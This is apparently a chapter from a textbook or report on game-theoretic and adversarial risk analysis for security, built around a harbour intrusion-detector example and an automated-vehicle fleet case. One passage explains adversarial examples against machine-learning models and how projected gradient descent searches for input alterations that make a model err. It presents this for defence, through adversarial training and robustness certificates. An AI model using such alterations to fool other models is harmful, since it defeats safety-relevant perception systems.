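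Many defenders have no test runs to rely on. In an example from Rass and colleagues, six experts rate the risk that remains when a defender uses software patches against a remote-access attack. Three say it is high, one medium and one low, and one gives no answer. The method keeps the whole distribution of answers rather than averaging them. It compares defences by their chance of the worst outcome, using lesser outcomes only to break ties. This preserves the disagreement, but the experts may still be wrong, and a small difference in the chance of the worst outcome outweighs any difference in the chances of lesser ones.

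Random switching protects the harbour only while the draw stays secret. Suppose the operators replace the nightly draw with a fixed rota, camera-led from Monday to Wednesday and radar-led from Thursday to Sunday. The proportions are still right, but an intruder who learns the rota can arrive in disguise on a Monday and succeed half the time. Even if intruders cannot choose their night, those who know the setting in advance will succeed in 3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × 40% = 44.3% of attempts on average, which is worse than leaving the detector radar-led permanently.

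Rass suggests a biased coin for a decision that comes up every day, such as whether to look for software patches. For actions at irregular intervals, he recommends drawing the waiting times from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last action does not help predict when the next will come. Some measures, such as installing another firewall, do not suit randomization because they cannot be partly carried out. If the solution gives the firewall a probability of 0.3, Rass takes this as a sign that the defender should install it, and the size of the probability as a rough guide to priority. That may be a sensible way to order purchases, but a defender who installs everything on the list is no longer playing the game that the analyst solved, so that game's value is not the residual risk of the new arrangement.

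The harbour solution itself is easy to check by putting 3/7 into the two formulas and seeing that the results agree. Larger games need an algorithm. Rass and colleagues used fictitious play, in which each simulated player repeatedly makes the best response to the other's past choices. In their small example, with two defences and two attacks, 1,000 rounds produced a strategy of patching with probability 0.875 and shutting down services with probability 0.125.

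Eight years later, Rass, König and Schauer (2025), in *Correction*, acknowledged that fictitious play can settle on a point that is not an equilibrium when the payoffs are distributions. They kept the numbers but renamed the solution a "lexicographic" equilibrium. This solution still limits the chance of the worst category of loss, but the attacker may be able to make lesser losses more likely. This problem does not arise when each payoff is a single number, as in the harbour.

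An analyst can also check a solution without trusting the algorithm. For any proposed defence, the analyst can calculate the loss from every attack in the model and report the largest. The coin-toss defence has a worst case of 30%, which is a valid guarantee even though the defence is not optimal. Similarly, an intruder who tossed a coin to choose between disguise and jamming would succeed at least 25% of the time, whatever the operators did. These two easy calculations show that the value of the game is between 25% and 30%.

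### A bound, and what it leaves out

The solved game gives the operators a strategy with the same miss rate whatever the weights on the two columns of the harbour's table. The operators therefore have an upper limit on the miss rate without having to forecast the attacks, even though the weights are still unknown.

At the equilibrium, the intruder uses disguise with probability 3/7, but this is not a forecast of what he will do. If the operators play their equilibrium strategy, he does equally well with disguise every night, jamming every night or any mix of the two, so he has no particular reason to choose 3/7. That probability matters only because it would leave the operators with nothing to gain by changing their strategy. Rass similarly warns that the attack probabilities in a solution describe one worst case, and that there may be many others.

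Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, criticise many game models for assuming unrealistically rational players who know each other's payoffs and beliefs. They add that such models have predicted behaviour poorly in experiments on bargaining and similar problems. These are serious objections to using an equilibrium as a forecast, but they hardly affect the 27.1% bound, which holds even if the intruder is confused, badly informed or choosing at random.

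The value is also a conditional risk, since it assumes that someone attempts an intrusion. The operators would miss at most 2.7 intrusions a year on average if there were ten attempts, and at most 27 if there were a hundred, but the game gives no estimate of the number of attempts. Bier and colleagues describe a US framework for protecting industrial sites that deliberately uses conditional risk for long-range planning, where nobody can assess an attacker's intent. The decision-tree model that the National Academies committee proposed for bioterrorism likewise drops the stages for how often attacks occur.

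The missing attempt rate matters when the harbour authority has to choose between spending money on the detector and on a sea wall. A better defence might also discourage intruders from trying, and the value of this game would not reflect that benefit.

### Is the bound too pessimistic?

Few real intruders study a detector's settings, and many have goals other than doing the most harm to the harbour. A defender who prepares for a perfect enemy may therefore seem to overstate the risk.

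Rass and colleagues answer that if the defender plays the minimax strategy, the expected loss cannot exceed the value, whatever the attacker's payoffs are. Under that strategy, every attack in the model has an expected loss at or below the value, which is 27.1% for the harbour. The attacker's aims affect only which attack he picks, and mixing attacks cannot raise the average above 27.1%. If the harbour's table had a third column for a fast dash through the entrance, which the detector misses 15% of the time under either setting, an intruder in a hurry might prefer the dash. The operators would then miss him 15% of the time, which is below the bound.

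The National Academies committee, which made the same argument about terrorists, added that preparing for the worst attack was simply good management.

This answer depends on three of the premises. If the list of attacks is incomplete, an intruder with unusual aims may be especially likely to use one that is missing. If the losses are wrong, an attack that looks harmless may do more damage than the game's value. For example, a protester who wants to embarrass the harbour authority on television might do great damage that a model counting only missed boats leaves out. If the operators leave the detector camera-led, an intruder who uses disguise out of habit will succeed half the time. The remaining premise, that someone has found the exact solution, is less important, because the worst-case loss under whatever defence the operators actually use is still a valid limit.

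The answer also concerns only whether the bound is safe, and a strategy with a safe bound can miss more attempts on average. If intruders keep to the mix of attacks in the operators' log, the minimax strategy misses 27.1% of attempts, while a camera-led detector misses 14%. The camera-led detector remains better on average until a little over a third of intruders learn its setting and respond to it.

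Rass proposed an extreme version of the cautious position in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015). Because an attacker's motives may differ from anything the defender imagines, he suggested ignoring all the available data about them and preparing for the worst case. This is hard to justify for a harbour with several years of records in which intruders kept jamming even after the setting changed, but easier for a new system with no records or where one successful attack would be a catastrophe.

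Pessimism can also come from the defender's side of the model. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix by Brown, Carlyle and Wood to the National Academies report, gives an example in which the defender makes one visible investment and faces three possible attacks, which would cause 6, 8 and 7 units of damage. The investment also pays for two kinds of emergency response. One reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 unit each, and the other reduces the damage from the second attack by 2 units. Dividing the response equally between the two kinds reduces the damage from each of the two worse attacks to 6.5, which is the model's answer.

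However, the defender in this model must divide the response without seeing which attack has occurred. A defender who could see it would put everything into the right kind of response, and no attack would cause more than 6 units. The extra half unit does not depend on how clever or hostile the attacker is, so learning more about him would not remove it.

### Equilibrium, minimax and commitment

A minimax strategy minimises a player's largest possible loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a *commitment game*, also called a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defence before choosing. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) recommends commitment games when a defender can set up a defence before an attacker acts, and ordinary equilibrium models when players choose without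 seeing each other's moves.

In pure conflict, all three give the same expected loss. The operators can announce that they will be camera-led with probability 3/7, and the miss rate will still be 27.1%, as long as the intruder sees only the probabilities and not the nightly draw. If the operators had to commit to one permanent, visible setting, their best choice would be radar-led, with a miss rate of 40%.

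The three differ when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose a disguised boat can carry twice as much contraband as one with a jammer, so the intruder gains 2 by getting in with a disguise and 1 by getting in with a jammer. The operators still count every miss as a loss of 1.

If the operators announce that they will be camera-led one night in five, disguise succeeds 18% of the time and jamming 34%. Disguise is then worth 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 to the intruder and jamming 1 × 0.34 = 0.34, so he chooses disguise. The announcement has steered him towards the attack that the operators are better at stopping. This works only if the announcement is binding. If the operators could change their minds, they would respond to disguise by going fully radar-led, and an intruder who expected this would switch to jamming. In the only equilibrium without a binding announcement, the operators are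 camera-led with probability 2/11 and the intruder uses disguise with probability 3/7.

| Approach | Probability of camera-led | Miss rate if the intruder's payoffs are as assumed | Miss rate in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 3/7 | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Equilibrium | 2/11 | 27.1% | 34.5% |
| Commitment | 1/5 | 18% | 34% |

Commitment looks by far the best in the third column, but the gain depends entirely on knowing what the intruder wants. If he values both methods equally, he will use jamming and succeed 34% of the time. The equilibrium strategy is no safer than commitment. Its expected miss rate happens to match the minimax figure of 27.1%, but only if the intruder also plays his equilibrium strategy. An analyst who reports 27.1% should say which calculation produced it, because only the minimax strategy guarantees that figure.

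A game may also have several equilibria. In pure conflict they all have the same value, so it does not matter which one the analyst finds. In other games their values can differ, and Zhu notes that the analyst then needs a further assumption to choose among them. Bier and colleagues prefer models in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, because these capture the attacker's ability to exploit weaknesses without modelling what each side believes about the other's beliefs.

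### Adversarial training as a game

Engineers use the same combination of a minimum and a maximum to train AI components that resist attack. The inputs that they worry about are adversarial examples, which are images or other data that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the usual remedy, called *adversarial training*. It chooses a model's parameters, θ, to solve

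min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f(x + δ; θ) is the model's output after the attacker adds the alteration δ. The attacker's strategy set is Δ, which contains the alterations he may use, such as those that change each pixel by no more than 2% of its range. The defender chooses θ. This is a game of pure conflict in which the attacker sees the finished model before choosing δ.

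In practice, the computer alternates between the two sides. It searches for a damaging alteration to each training image, then adjusts the model to handle the altered images better. The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It calculates how each pixel affects the loss, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit. It repeats these steps many times.

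Such a search gives a *lower bound* on the worst-case loss, because it may miss a more damaging alteration. In an example from Rios Insua and colleagues, a simple network classifies 99% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 62% after a quick attack based on the same kind of calculation. The worst-case error for alterations of that size is therefore at least 38%, and a more thorough search might raise this bound. Checking every possible alteration would give the exact worst case, but Rios Insua and colleagues report that exact calculation is intractable for moderate or large networks. If a search finds no damaging alteration, the model may be robust or the search may be poor.

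A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no alteration in Δ can change the model's answer for a particular image. One way to get such a proof is to replace each pixel with the range of values it could take after an alteration, then calculate the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If the correct answer scores highest across the whole range, the image is certified. The share of images without a certificate is an *upper bound* on the worst-case error.

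This bound can be loose because the calculation doesn't account for how quantities are related. Suppose two units in a network both equal x, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the ranges puts it between −2 and 2. This looseness can grow from layer to layer.

Suppose engineers test the harbour's image model on 1,000 pictures of boats. An attack search makes the model miss 220 of them, including those it misses without any alteration. Certificates show that another 640 are safe. The remaining 140 are unresolved, so the worst-case miss rate on these pictures is between 22% and 36%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could narrow that range. These invented figures apply only to alterations in Δ. If Δ contains only small changes to pixels, a certificate doesn't show that the model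 would detect a boat with a tarpaulin over its bow.

Both bounds also describe one particular model, but the value of the training game depends on the best model available. If engineers certify that a model's worst-case error is at most 36%, the value cannot be higher than that. But an attack that defeats this model 22% of the time does not show that the value is at least 22%, because a better model might resist it. So engineers can bound a model's worst-case loss without knowing its exploitability, which also depends on how well the best available model would do.

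A single trained model is like a detector with one permanent, visible setting, so some researchers choose between several models at random. Suppose one image model fails only when the attacker adds stripes to the boat, and another fails only when he adds spots. If the system always uses the same model, an attacker who can study it will defeat it every time. If the system picks one of the two at random for each image, stripes and spots each succeed only half the time. An alteration that fools both models would still work every time, so the benefit depends on how different their weaknesses are.

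Rios Insua and colleagues classify randomisation as security by obscurity, which usually means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. The label is only partly fair, because only the draw has to stay secret, and the attacker may know both models and the probabilities.

Randomising is much less useful against someone who can try again. A smuggler caught at the harbour loses the boat, but a spammer can resend the same message many times at almost no cost. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97%. Using the same model every time for a given sender would stop him from resending a message until it got through by luck, but he could then work out which model he faced and use the alteration that always defeats it.

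## Estimating what the attacker will choose

The minimax strategy keeps the harbour's miss rate at or below 27.1% whatever intruders want, but the operators may know something about them. Suppose disguising a boat takes days of work, while a jammer starts at the press of a button. Intruders who dislike the extra work will use disguise less often than its success rate alone would suggest. The operators could then miss fewer boats by letting the camera lead more often. They need to forecast the attack to decide how much more often it should lead.

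### Common knowledge and shared priors

An equilibrium is a doubtful forecast, as Bier and colleagues objected, because it assumes rational players who know each other's payoffs. The payoffs must also be *common knowledge*, which means that both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. To work out that the detector is camera-led with probability 3/7, the harbour intruder would have to know all four miss rates and be sure that the operators rely on the same figures, but he has not seen the trials.

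Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that opponents in security problems hide what they want, and that when a game has several equilibria, the sides may choose strategies from different ones. They consider none of these objections decisive and acknowledge that game theorists have worked hard to address them.

The main way to handle missing knowledge is the *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi proposed in 1967. Each player has a *type*, hidden from the opponent, that determines the player's payoffs and beliefs. Both players start from the same probability distribution over the possible types, called a *common prior*, and this prior is common knowledge. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no type of either player can gain by acting differently.

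In the harbour example, let the intruder's type be the penalty he incurs by using disguise, measured as a loss in success probability. A penalty of 0.1 cancels out a 10-percentage-point advantage in the chance of getting in. Jamming carries no penalty. The intruder knows his own penalty, and the operators believe that any value between 0 and 0.3 is equally likely. If intruders cannot observe how often the camera leads, then in equilibrium the operators use the camera-led setting 61% of the time and 43% of intruders use disguise.

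The intruder can work out the 61% only because he knows what the operators believe about his cost. If he wrongly thinks they put it between 0 and 0.1, he will expect the detector to be camera-led 49% of the time, and only one intruder in seven will find disguise worthwhile. The operators would then do best to leave the detector camera-led every night and miss 16% of attempts, but they cannot learn this from an equilibrium that assumes a shared prior.

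In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua (2012) object that computing such an equilibrium would require players to disclose their true beliefs about each other. Governments and terrorists do not do this, and neither do harbour operators and smugglers.

### Adversarial risk analysis

*Adversarial risk analysis* does without the shared prior by advising only one side. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks developed it in the late 2000s. The defender treats the attack as an uncertain event, as in ordinary risk analysis, but derives its probability from a model of the attacker's decision. A 2009 talk by Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, also entitled *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, sets out the procedure:

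1. Write down the attacker's decision problem: what he can do, what he can observe first, and what each outcome would bring him.
2. Put probability distributions on the parts that the defender doesn't know, which are the attacker's payoffs (or utilities) and his beliefs about what will succeed.
3. Draw one set of payoffs and beliefs at random from those distributions, and find the attack that would be best for an attacker who had them. Repeat this many times.
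4. Count how often each attack comes out best. These shares are the attack probabilities.
5. Choose the defence with the lowest expected loss.

When the attacker can observe the defence, the analyst repeats steps 3 and 4 for every defence under consideration. For draw k, let u_k(d, a, s) be the attacker's payoff if defence d and attack a lead to outcome s, and let p_k(s | d, a) be the probability that he gives to that outcome. His best attack is

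a_k(d) = the attack a that maximises Σ p_k(s | d, a) × u_k(d, a, s),

where the sum runs over the outcomes. After K draws, the attack probabilities are

P(a | d) ≈ (number of draws in which a_k(d) = a) / K,

and the defender chooses

d* = the defence d that minimises Σ P(a | d) × L(d, a),

where the sum runs over the attacks and L(d, a) is the defender's own estimate of the loss. These are the conditional probabilities that a hazard model lacks, because they change whenever the defence does.

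The attacker's beliefs p_k may differ from the defender's test results. An attacker may overrate a method that rarely works, and the procedure then predicts that he will use it. This partly answers DHS's complaint about models in which terrorists always know which attack is the most damaging, but the defender still has to describe what the attacker might believe.

Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in such a model. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have chosen, such as whether a camera-led detector misses a particular disguised boat. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the attacker's payoffs, beliefs and resources, such as the cost of disguise. *Concept* uncertainty is about how the attacker makes decisions, such as whether he calculates carefully, follows a habit or tosses a coin.

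### The harbour with an uncertain cost

Suppose the operators announce the probability p that the detector is camera-led, or that intruders find it out, while the nightly draw stays secret. Disguise succeeds with probability 0.10 + 0.40p and jamming with probability 0.40 − 0.30p, so the advantage of disguise is 0.70p − 0.30. An intruder will use disguise if it costs him less than that. Because the operators think his cost is uniform between 0 and 0.3, the probability of disguise is

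P(disguise | p) = (0.70p − 0.30) / 0.30

for values of p between 3/7 and 6/7. The expected miss rate is the miss rate against jamming plus the extra misses from those who choose disguise:

R(p) = 0.40 − 0.30p + (0.70p − 0.30)² / 0.30.

| Camera-led | Disguise succeeds | Jamming succeeds | Share using disguise | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (minimax) | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0% | 27.1% |
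| 52% | 30.8% | 24.4% | 21% | 25.8% |
| 60% | 34.0% | 22.0% | 40% | 26.8% |
| 70% | 38.0% | 19.0% | 63% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 50.0% |

The operators do best by being camera-led 52% of the time. They then expect disguise in 21% of attempts and a miss rate of 25.8%. They accept more losses to the few intruders with a low cost of disguise in order to stop more of the many who jam. This example can be solved by hand, but an analyst could also estimate the 21% by drawing 1,000 random costs between 0 and 0.3 and counting those below 0.064, the advantage of disguise at p = 0.52. The typical sampling error would be about 1.3 percentage points.

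The 52% strategy improves on the minimax strategy by a little over one percentage point, but the operators give up some of their guarantee. If disguise costs intruders nothing, they will all use it and 30.8% will get through. If it costs between 0 and 0.1, the share of disguised boats would be 64% and the miss rate 28.5%, which is also worse than the minimax rate of 27.1%. If the operators are unsure whether their cost estimate is right or disguise is free, the 52% strategy has the lower average miss rate only if they put the chance that disguise is free below about 27%.

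The operators can check the forecast of 21%, unlike the minimax bound. If 30 of the next 50 intruders come in disguise, the operators should doubt their estimate of the cost.

A Bayesian game in which the intruder observes p has the same solution. Banks and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever the attacker sees the defence before choosing. The operators' beliefs about the cost replace the common prior, and the intruder doesn't need to know those beliefs because he can respond directly to the defence. When neither side sees the other's choice, the two methods can give different answers.

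Adversarial risk analysis can also use a log of past attacks. For an attacker who follows habits, Banks and colleagues suggest starting with a notional count for each type of attack, adding the number of times it has occurred, and dividing by the sum of all the notional and observed counts. Operators who start with 2 notional disguises and 8 notional jammings, then see 6 disguised boats in 10 attempts, would estimate the probability of disguise as 8/20, or 40%. As with the earlier log, the estimate may not hold in a different setting.

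### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Every simulated intruder so far picks the attack that is best for him. The forecast contains probabilities only because the operators are unsure of his cost. A *quantal response* model instead assumes that the attacker himself is inconsistent, so that he chooses better options more often but not always. In its usual form, the probability of attack a is

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / Σ exp(λ × u(b)),

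where u(a) is the attacker's expected payoff from attack a, and the sum runs over all his possible attacks b. The number λ measures his precision. At λ = 0 he chooses completely at random, and as λ grows he comes ever closer to always making his best response.

Against a camera-led detector, and ignoring costs, disguise is worth 0.50 to the intruder and jamming 0.10. The results are

| Precision λ | Intruders using disguise | Miss rate |
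|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 88% | 45% |
| 10 | 98% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

λ has meaning only relative to the scale of the payoffs. If the analyst measured success in percentage points, the same 88% would need a λ of 0.05. The analyst therefore can't reuse an estimate of λ directly in a model whose payoffs are on a different scale.

An older method, which Rios and Rios Insua attribute to Paté-Cornell and Guikema, makes the probability of each attack proportional to its expected payoff. Here it would give disguise a probability of 0.50 / 0.60 = 83%. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises his expected payoff would certainly choose the best attack. The objection is fair for such attackers, but many real attackers do not maximise expected payoff. A more basic problem is that the probabilities depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to both payoffs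 does not change which attack is better or by how much, yet it lowers the probability of disguise from 83% to 58%. The quantal response formula avoids this problem because it depends only on differences between payoffs.

Errors by the attacker matter much less when the defence has no obvious weak point. Under the minimax strategy, a careless intruder does exactly as well as a careful one. If the operators knew that λ was 5 and chose their strategy accordingly, they would be camera-led 39% of the time and miss 27.0% of attempts instead of 27.1%. Knowing the intruder's precision would help them estimate the risk of a fixed setting, but would hardly help them do better than the minimax strategy.

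*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024), a paper on hiding messages inside other data, models both sides with quantal response and calculates risk from the resulting probabilities. It also considers a mixture of attackers who reason to different depths, and the worst case over a set of plausible attack mixes. An analyst who runs all three can see whether the risk estimate depends heavily on how the attacker thinks.

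### Beliefs about beliefs

If the intruder cannot observe the defence, his choice depends on what he expects the operators to do. That depends on what he thinks they expect of him, and this reasoning can continue without end. *Level-k* models limit it by assigning each player a depth of reasoning. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, and so on. Suppose that level-0 players in the harbour choose by tossing a coin.

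| Depth of reasoning | Intruder chooses | Operators choose |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| Level 1 | Disguise | Radar-led |
| Level 2 | Jamming | Radar-led |
| Level 3 | Jamming | Camera-led |
| Level 4 | Disguise | Camera-led |

The choices keep changing, however many levels of reasoning are added. Operators who expect a level-1 intruder will rely mainly on the radar and expect to miss 10% of attempts. If the intruder reasons one level further than they expected, he will jam the radar and succeed in 40% of attempts.

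Banks and colleagues cite research by Stahl and Wilson in which people rarely reasoned beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. If the operators are still unsure which level applies, they can average over the possibilities. If they assign a probability of 20% to level 0, 50% to level 1 and 30% to level 2, the chance of disguise is 10% + 50% = 60%. The radar-led setting would then miss 22% of attempts and the camera-led setting 34%.

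Rios and Rios Insua recommend continuing the chain for as long as the defender has information about the next step, then using a distribution that favours no particular choice. They require a sensitivity test before anyone relies on the result. In their example, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing whether marshals are aboard. The government thinks one class of attacker can analyse its decision, so it models that analysis. It has no such information about the other class, and assumes these attackers think marshals are more likely than not to be aboard.

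By the government's own figures, its expected payoff on a scale from 0 to 100 is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without them, where q is the probability of an attempted hijacking. Marshals are the better choice if q is above about 31%, so the government only needs to estimate q precisely enough to tell which side of that threshold it is on. If every plausible way of ending the chain puts q on the same side, the government doesn't need to decide which way is right.

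The stopping point can greatly change the advice. In *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2008) advise Daphne, who values an object at 100 and thinks that her rival, Apollo, values it at between 60 and 90. They replace the deeper levels of reasoning with a rule of thumb for what Apollo expects her to bid, and conclude that she should bid 30.6. If Daphne instead stops earlier and assumes that Apollo thinks she is equally likely to make any bid up to 100, his best bid is half his valuation, or between 30 and 45. A bid of 30.6 would then almost certainly lose, and her best bid rises to about 44.

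The problem is smaller when attackers can observe the defence. An intruder who knows how often the detector is camera-led does not need to guess what the operators think of him. The operators still have to estimate his payoffs and his beliefs about success, but not what he believes they think of him.

### A fleet of automated vehicles

*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial risk analysis to a company that rents out automated vehicles. The example simplifies a real case and covers one year. The framework extends *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), which covered accidental and deliberate threats but did not divide the system into AI and other components.

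Each vehicle has three parts. Attackers can directly target the perception system, which uses radar and other sensors, and the location system, which uses GPS. They can reach the third, the decision and control system, only through the other two. The model gives each part a probability of failing to stop an attack, then simulates how attacks spread.

Denial-of-service attacks, which put a system out of action, and malicious or faulty software updates are not aimed at this company in particular. The other threats come from a terrorist group and a criminal gang. Both can try to fool the vehicles' AI components, for example by altering traffic signs, and the terrorists can also jam wireless signals. The company counts the financial cost of lost data, damaged equipment, and downtime, which it values at €100 an hour.

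The terrorists want notoriety and the gang wants personal data to sell, and both want to avoid detection. Each group can see the company's defences and can attack one of two rival companies instead. For each group, Camacho and colleagues simulate 10,000 decisions with different payoffs and beliefs, and count how often the group attacks this company and through which part of the vehicle. On average, the terrorists believe that an attack on a single part has a 75% chance of fooling the AI without a special defence and a 15% chance with one. Unlike in the harbour game, a defence in this model can reduce the number of attempts by sending attackers elsewhere.

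The company can spend up to €3,400 on a firewall, a module that makes the AI components harder to fool, a package of software patching and monitoring, and insurance. The best affordable combination is the AI module, the patching package and basic insurance, which together cost €2,300.

| | Before new protection | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded in the worst 5% of years | €1.32 million | €59,520 |
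| Average loss in those years | €1.498 million | €72,756 |
| Chance of a year without loss | 0% | 17.4% |

These figures illustrate the method and don't measure how safe such vehicles are. The costs and many other inputs come from public sources or from two members of the research team, an expert in cybersecurity and an expert in financial planning. The attack rates are based on expert judgement, with the terrorists making an average of four attacks a year and the gang three. Camacho and colleagues had no information about the rivals' security, so they treated every probability of a successful attack on a rival as equally likely.

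The rate of denial-of-service attacks, 32 a year, is especially doubtful. It comes from the number of US transport organisations that reported being victims in 2022, but a count of victims across a whole sector is not a rate for one company. Most of the financial risk in the example comes from these attacks, whose frequency the model treats as fixed, as a hazard model would. With about 90% of them succeeding at an average financial cost of €21,000, they produce roughly €600,000 a year in expected losses before any new protection. The terrorists and the gang together would cause only about €164,000 a year in expected financial losses, even if they always attacked this company and always succeeded.

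For AI components, Camacho and colleagues propose estimating the chance of failure from *security evaluation curves*, which plot a model's accuracy against the strength of an attack. In one test on handwritten digits, an attack of moderate strength caused errors in 13% of cases without a defence and 7% with one. The vehicle example assumes a far larger benefit from its AI module. When the terrorists try to fool the perception system, the chance that it fails to stop them falls from 96% to 2.5% with the module. A company would have to measure the module's effect on its own vehicles before relying on the recommendation.

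The model values each death that the terrorists expect to cause at €6 million and assumes they are strongly attracted to risk. If all the amounts are in euros, one extra death multiplies the payoff from a successful attack by about 8,000 at the middle of the assumed range. A defence that cuts the terrorists' chance of success to a fifth would then do little by itself to deter them.

Camacho and colleagues varied the company's risk aversion over a wide range, and the same combination ranked first throughout. That is reassuring, but varying the attackers' payoffs and beliefs in a similar way would be a better check, because this method differs from a hazard model in predicting what attackers will choose.

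### Later applications

More recent work has extended the method, but it still requires judgement. In *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment*, Rajala (2026) applies it to a water utility and a nursing home to look for the defences that give the best protection at each level of cost. He reports considerable difficulty choosing the parameters and doing the computation, but found that building the model helped to show what each side knows about the other. In *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support*, Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues use the method to decide when a company should release an AI system, with competitors rather than attackers as the opponents.

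*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is more cautious. It models an attacker who studies a financial system's defences before acting, but describes his aims, his costs and the help he gets from AI as unknown. It uses the types of attacker as a list of stress tests instead of estimating how likely each one is. It suggests that tests of AI models' hacking ability might eventually supply some of the missing numbers, though such tests are new and the ability they measure keeps changing. Without probabilities for the types, an analyst can say how bad each case would be but cannot calculate an average such as the harbour's 25.8%.

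### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Brown and Cox object that the attacker may know things the analyst does not, and their objection also applies to adversarial risk analysis. Bayesians respond by assigning probabilities to what the attacker might know, as in the example of the attacker who could research target B.

Suppose the harbour's operators think there is a 10% chance that an intruder has an informant who tells him each night's setting. Such an intruder would use disguise on camera-led nights and jamming on radar-led ones, whatever his cost within the assumed range, and would succeed about 45% of the time against the 52% strategy. This possibility raises the expected miss rate from 25.8% to 27.7%. The best strategy barely changes, so the operators should try to find out whether there is an informant rather than adjust the probabilities.

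This reply works only for secrets the analyst can imagine. Operators who never think of an informant will report 25.8%, and simulating more intruders won't correct the figure, because every draw comes from the distributions they wrote down. The 10% chance of an informant is also a judgement that no record supports. Rios and Rios Insua's sensitivity test helps here. At a 30% chance of an informant, the expected miss rate would be about 32%, which is worse than the 30.8% the operators might have thought was their worst case.

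## Assigning payoffs

The forecast that 21% of intruders would use disguise depended on how much disguise disadvantages the intruder, which nobody had measured. The operators assumed a disadvantage between 0 and 0.30, expressed as a loss in success probability. Any game needs payoffs for both players. The operators can work out their own losses, which a safety assessment is already meant to state, but they have to infer the intruder's gains.

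The operators can calculate the 27.1% bound from their own losses alone. They also need the intruder's gains if they want to predict which attack he will choose, or whether he will attack at all.

### Weighing unlike harms

So far every missed boat has counted as a loss of 1. Now suppose disguised boats land contraband, while jamming crews race through the ferry lane and may injure passengers if nobody warns the ferries. Missing a jamming crew is then worse than missing a disguised boat, and the operators have to say how much worse.

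A common solution is to convert every harm into money. The case study in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* values a small Spanish company's premises at €5 million, its computers at €200,000 and its market share at €1.5 million, so that losses from fires, viruses and hostile attacks can be compared with the price of the defences. In this model, a two-hour fire destroys the whole building, but the case study has no entry for harm to the 60 people who work there, although the framework could include one.

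Leaving a consequence out of a payoff can matter more than giving it the wrong weight. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) gives an example in which an organisation defends itself against a malicious employee. The organisation's payoff depends on whether the attack succeeds and whether the attacker is identified, but not on the size of the attack. Because large attacks are easier to stop and detect, the organisation appears to do better when the attack is large. With anomaly-detection software in place, its expected payoff is 11.5 for a large attack and −13 for a small one.

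Some people will not accept any exchange rate between injured passengers and contraband. The harbour authority could instead set a limit, for example that the detector must miss no more than 20% of jamming crews. The detector would then have to be camera-led at least two-thirds of the time, and up to 36.7% of disguised boats would get through. The limit still implies an exchange rate between the two harms, but the authority can see what it is giving up.

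### Why a severity category is not a payoff

Safety assessments often sort harms into categories such as minor, serious and catastrophic, then combine them with likelihood categories in a grid called a risk matrix. Following earlier work by Cox, *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* criticises these grids because they can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

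Numbering the severity categories in order is not enough to assign payoffs, because the best strategy also depends on how much worse one loss is than another. Suppose the assessment rates a missed disguised boat as minor and a missed jamming crew as serious. If the operators record these as losses of 1 and 2, with 0 for a boat they catch, their minimax strategy is to be camera-led on 70% of nights. If they record them as 1 and 5, the order is the same, but the minimax strategy is to be camera-led every night.

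A mixed strategy balances one expected loss against another, so losses must be measured on an *interval scale*, where the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers are meaningful. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Losses of 10, 12 and 14 would give the same 70% as losses of 0, 1 and 2, because the two gaps in each set are equal.

Analysts can build such a scale by asking the responsible person to compare gambles. For example, they can ask the harbour authority whether it would rather miss one disguised boat for certain, or take some chance of missing a jamming crew and otherwise miss nothing. If it is indifferent when that chance is 50%, the loss from missing the crew is twice the loss from missing the boat. If it is indifferent at 20%, the loss is five times as large.

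The answers need checking. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* describes the Spanish company as risk-averse, but the company regarded a certain loss of €2.66 million as equivalent to an even chance of losing €7 million or nothing. That gamble loses €3.5 million on average, so the company would rather take it than lose €3 million for certain, which is risk-seeking.

### Evidence about the attacker's gains

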